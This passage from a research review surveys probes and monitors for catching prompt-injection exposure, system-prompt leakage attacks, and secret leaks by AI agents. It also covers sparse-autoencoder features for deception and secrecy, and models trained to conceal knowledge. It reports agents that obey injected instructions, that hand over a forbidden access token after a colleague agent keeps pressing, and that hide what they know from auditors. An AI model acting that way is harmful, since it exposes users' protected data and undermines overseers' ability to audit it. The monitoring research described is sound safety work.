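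Zhang and colleagues also used the method with a different added sentence to detect harmful questions, and got an AUROC of 0.995. Success on both tasks isn't enough to show that the two signals are different. That would require testing each detector on the other's task.

Recognising an attack is different from intending to comply with it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that read emails or web pages containing an attacker's instructions. The researchers labelled each case by whether such instructions were present, regardless of whether the agent obeyed them. Linear probes had AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.98 in eight models, on attacks and tasks unlike those in training. The probes also remained accurate on attacks that the researchers had refined until the agents obeyed. The models' hidden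 states therefore contained some information about the attack even when the agents followed it, much as other models judge a disclosure improper and then make it.

Activations may be unnecessary if the aim is only to catch attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a system that uses only a user's queries and how they relate to each other over a conversation. It detected 99.98% of attacks from families absent from its training data, with no false alarms.

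### Permitted and forbidden disclosures

A privacy monitor should react differently to a forbidden disclosure and a permitted one, even if both reveal the same information. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) is one of the few papers to test this for secrets. In its experiments, one AI agent holds a secret, such as an access token for a company's software, and has been told never to share it. Another agent, which poses no obvious threat, keeps asking for it as a colleague would, for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses for a while and then gives in.

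A linear probe predicts whether the agent's next output will contain the secret. Raghav compared each leaking output only with outputs from the same scenario and round, so the probe could not score well just by learning which scenarios are risky. On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe's AUROC was 0.98. At a threshold set to flag 5% of outputs in conversations where nobody asked for the secret, it caught 31 of 38 leaks. But in the episodes with a persistent colleague, only 24% of the outputs it flagged contained the secret.

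A classifier that counted words in the latest message had an AUROC of 0.96 on the same episodes, within the margin of error of the probe's. The model's activations therefore added little to what a trained classifier could learn from the text. A commercial text monitor that wasn't trained on these examples scored only 0.75, so comparing the probe only with that monitor would have made the activations look much more informative than they were.

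The signal also appeared late. In the development episodes, the probe's AUROC was 0.96 for the output that leaked, 0.75 for predicting the leak one output earlier, and 0.53 for predicting whether the agent would ever leak. If the leak was already determined many rounds in advance, this probe couldn't detect that.

To test whether the probe responds to the rule, Raghav replayed the leaking cases with an order that allowed sharing, leaving the earlier refusals in the conversation. The median change in the probe's score was zero. In new episodes, when the agent disclosed the secret immediately after reading it from a file, 97% to 100% of disclosures crossed the alarm threshold, whether or not the order allowed them. At other times, 61% of forbidden disclosures crossed it, compared with 33% of permitted ones. But the colleague had pressed the agent only in the forbidden cases, so the pressure,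 rather than the rule, may explain the difference.

Raghav concludes that the probe mostly detects that a disclosure is coming, not that it is a violation. In the clinic, a monitor like this might flag both the letter to the specialist and the email to the employer. It would be more useful for information that should never leave the system, such as an access token. In these experiments, though, a filter that looked for the exact token would have caught every leak. The probe might do better than a filter on reworded or encoded secrets, but he did not test those.

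### Features for secrecy

A secrecy feature could represent information that should be protected, or it could represent concealment as a theme. Telling these apart would require comparing the feature's activity on text about concealment that the model doesn't have to protect, such as a spy novel, with its activity on confidential text that never mentions secrets, such as a private table of delivery dates.

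In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. They found features for lying, deception and power-seeking, among many others. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* also lists secrecy among the features they found, next to power-seeking and manipulation. That grouping suggests the secrecy feature has more to do with concealment and deceit than with the ordinary confidentiality of a doctor or a payroll clerk, but a feature's name and the features listed beside it are weak evidence of what it represents.

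Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of such features. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. The same caution applies to secrets, since a model can know what a secret is without treating the code in its prompt as one.

Amplifying a feature would not establish what it represents either. According to the summary, amplifying a feature that is active on scam emails can make Claude write scam emails. Amplifying a secrecy feature might similarly make a model write about secrets, or it might make the model withhold information.

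Later researchers have used SAEs on models that withhold information, mainly to identify that information. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studied models trained to keep a particular secret. The features shown respond to gold and other precious metals in a model whose secret word was "gold", and to women and gender in a model that concealed its knowledge that the user was female. These features represent the content of the secret, and similar ones would presumably be active in a model that discussed gold openly.

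*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) did something similar with models that avoid topics that are politically sensitive in China. When the researchers asked how Falun Gong practitioners abroad organise protests and awareness campaigns, a feature for distributing leaflets was active. This could help an auditor guess at the model's knowledge, but the question already mentions awareness campaigns, so the feature may reflect the question's subject rather than hidden knowledge. Both studies aimed to recover hidden content, so the lack of a secrecy feature among their examples is not evidence that the models have none.

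Some of a model's behaviour depends on what it is told to do with a secret. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories while holding a secret word. When told not to reveal the word, most wrote stories close to its meaning. Claude Opus 4.6, given "lighthouse", described an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When told to hide the word actively, models steered their stories away from its meaning. Given "patience", Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and drives off at over ninety.

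The models must therefore combine the word with information about their instructions. That information could be as simple as "avoid this subject", which would apply equally to a request for a story without animals. A probe for secrecy would have to distinguish a word the model must keep secret from one it must leave out for reasons of style.

An experimenter could train such a probe on texts containing the code to the medicine cabinet. The system prompt would say that the code is private in half of the texts and that it is posted on the wall for everyone to read in the other half. The experimenter would then test the probe on confidential and public versions of other information, such as a merger plan, a surprise party and the patient's diagnosis. If the probe distinguished the two versions in every case and did not respond to spy novels or requests for weapons, the model would have a general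 signal for protected information that is separate from harm. To count as a signal for privacy violations, it would also have to change with the recipient, because the clinic's letter to the specialist contains the confidential diagnosis without violating the patient's privacy.
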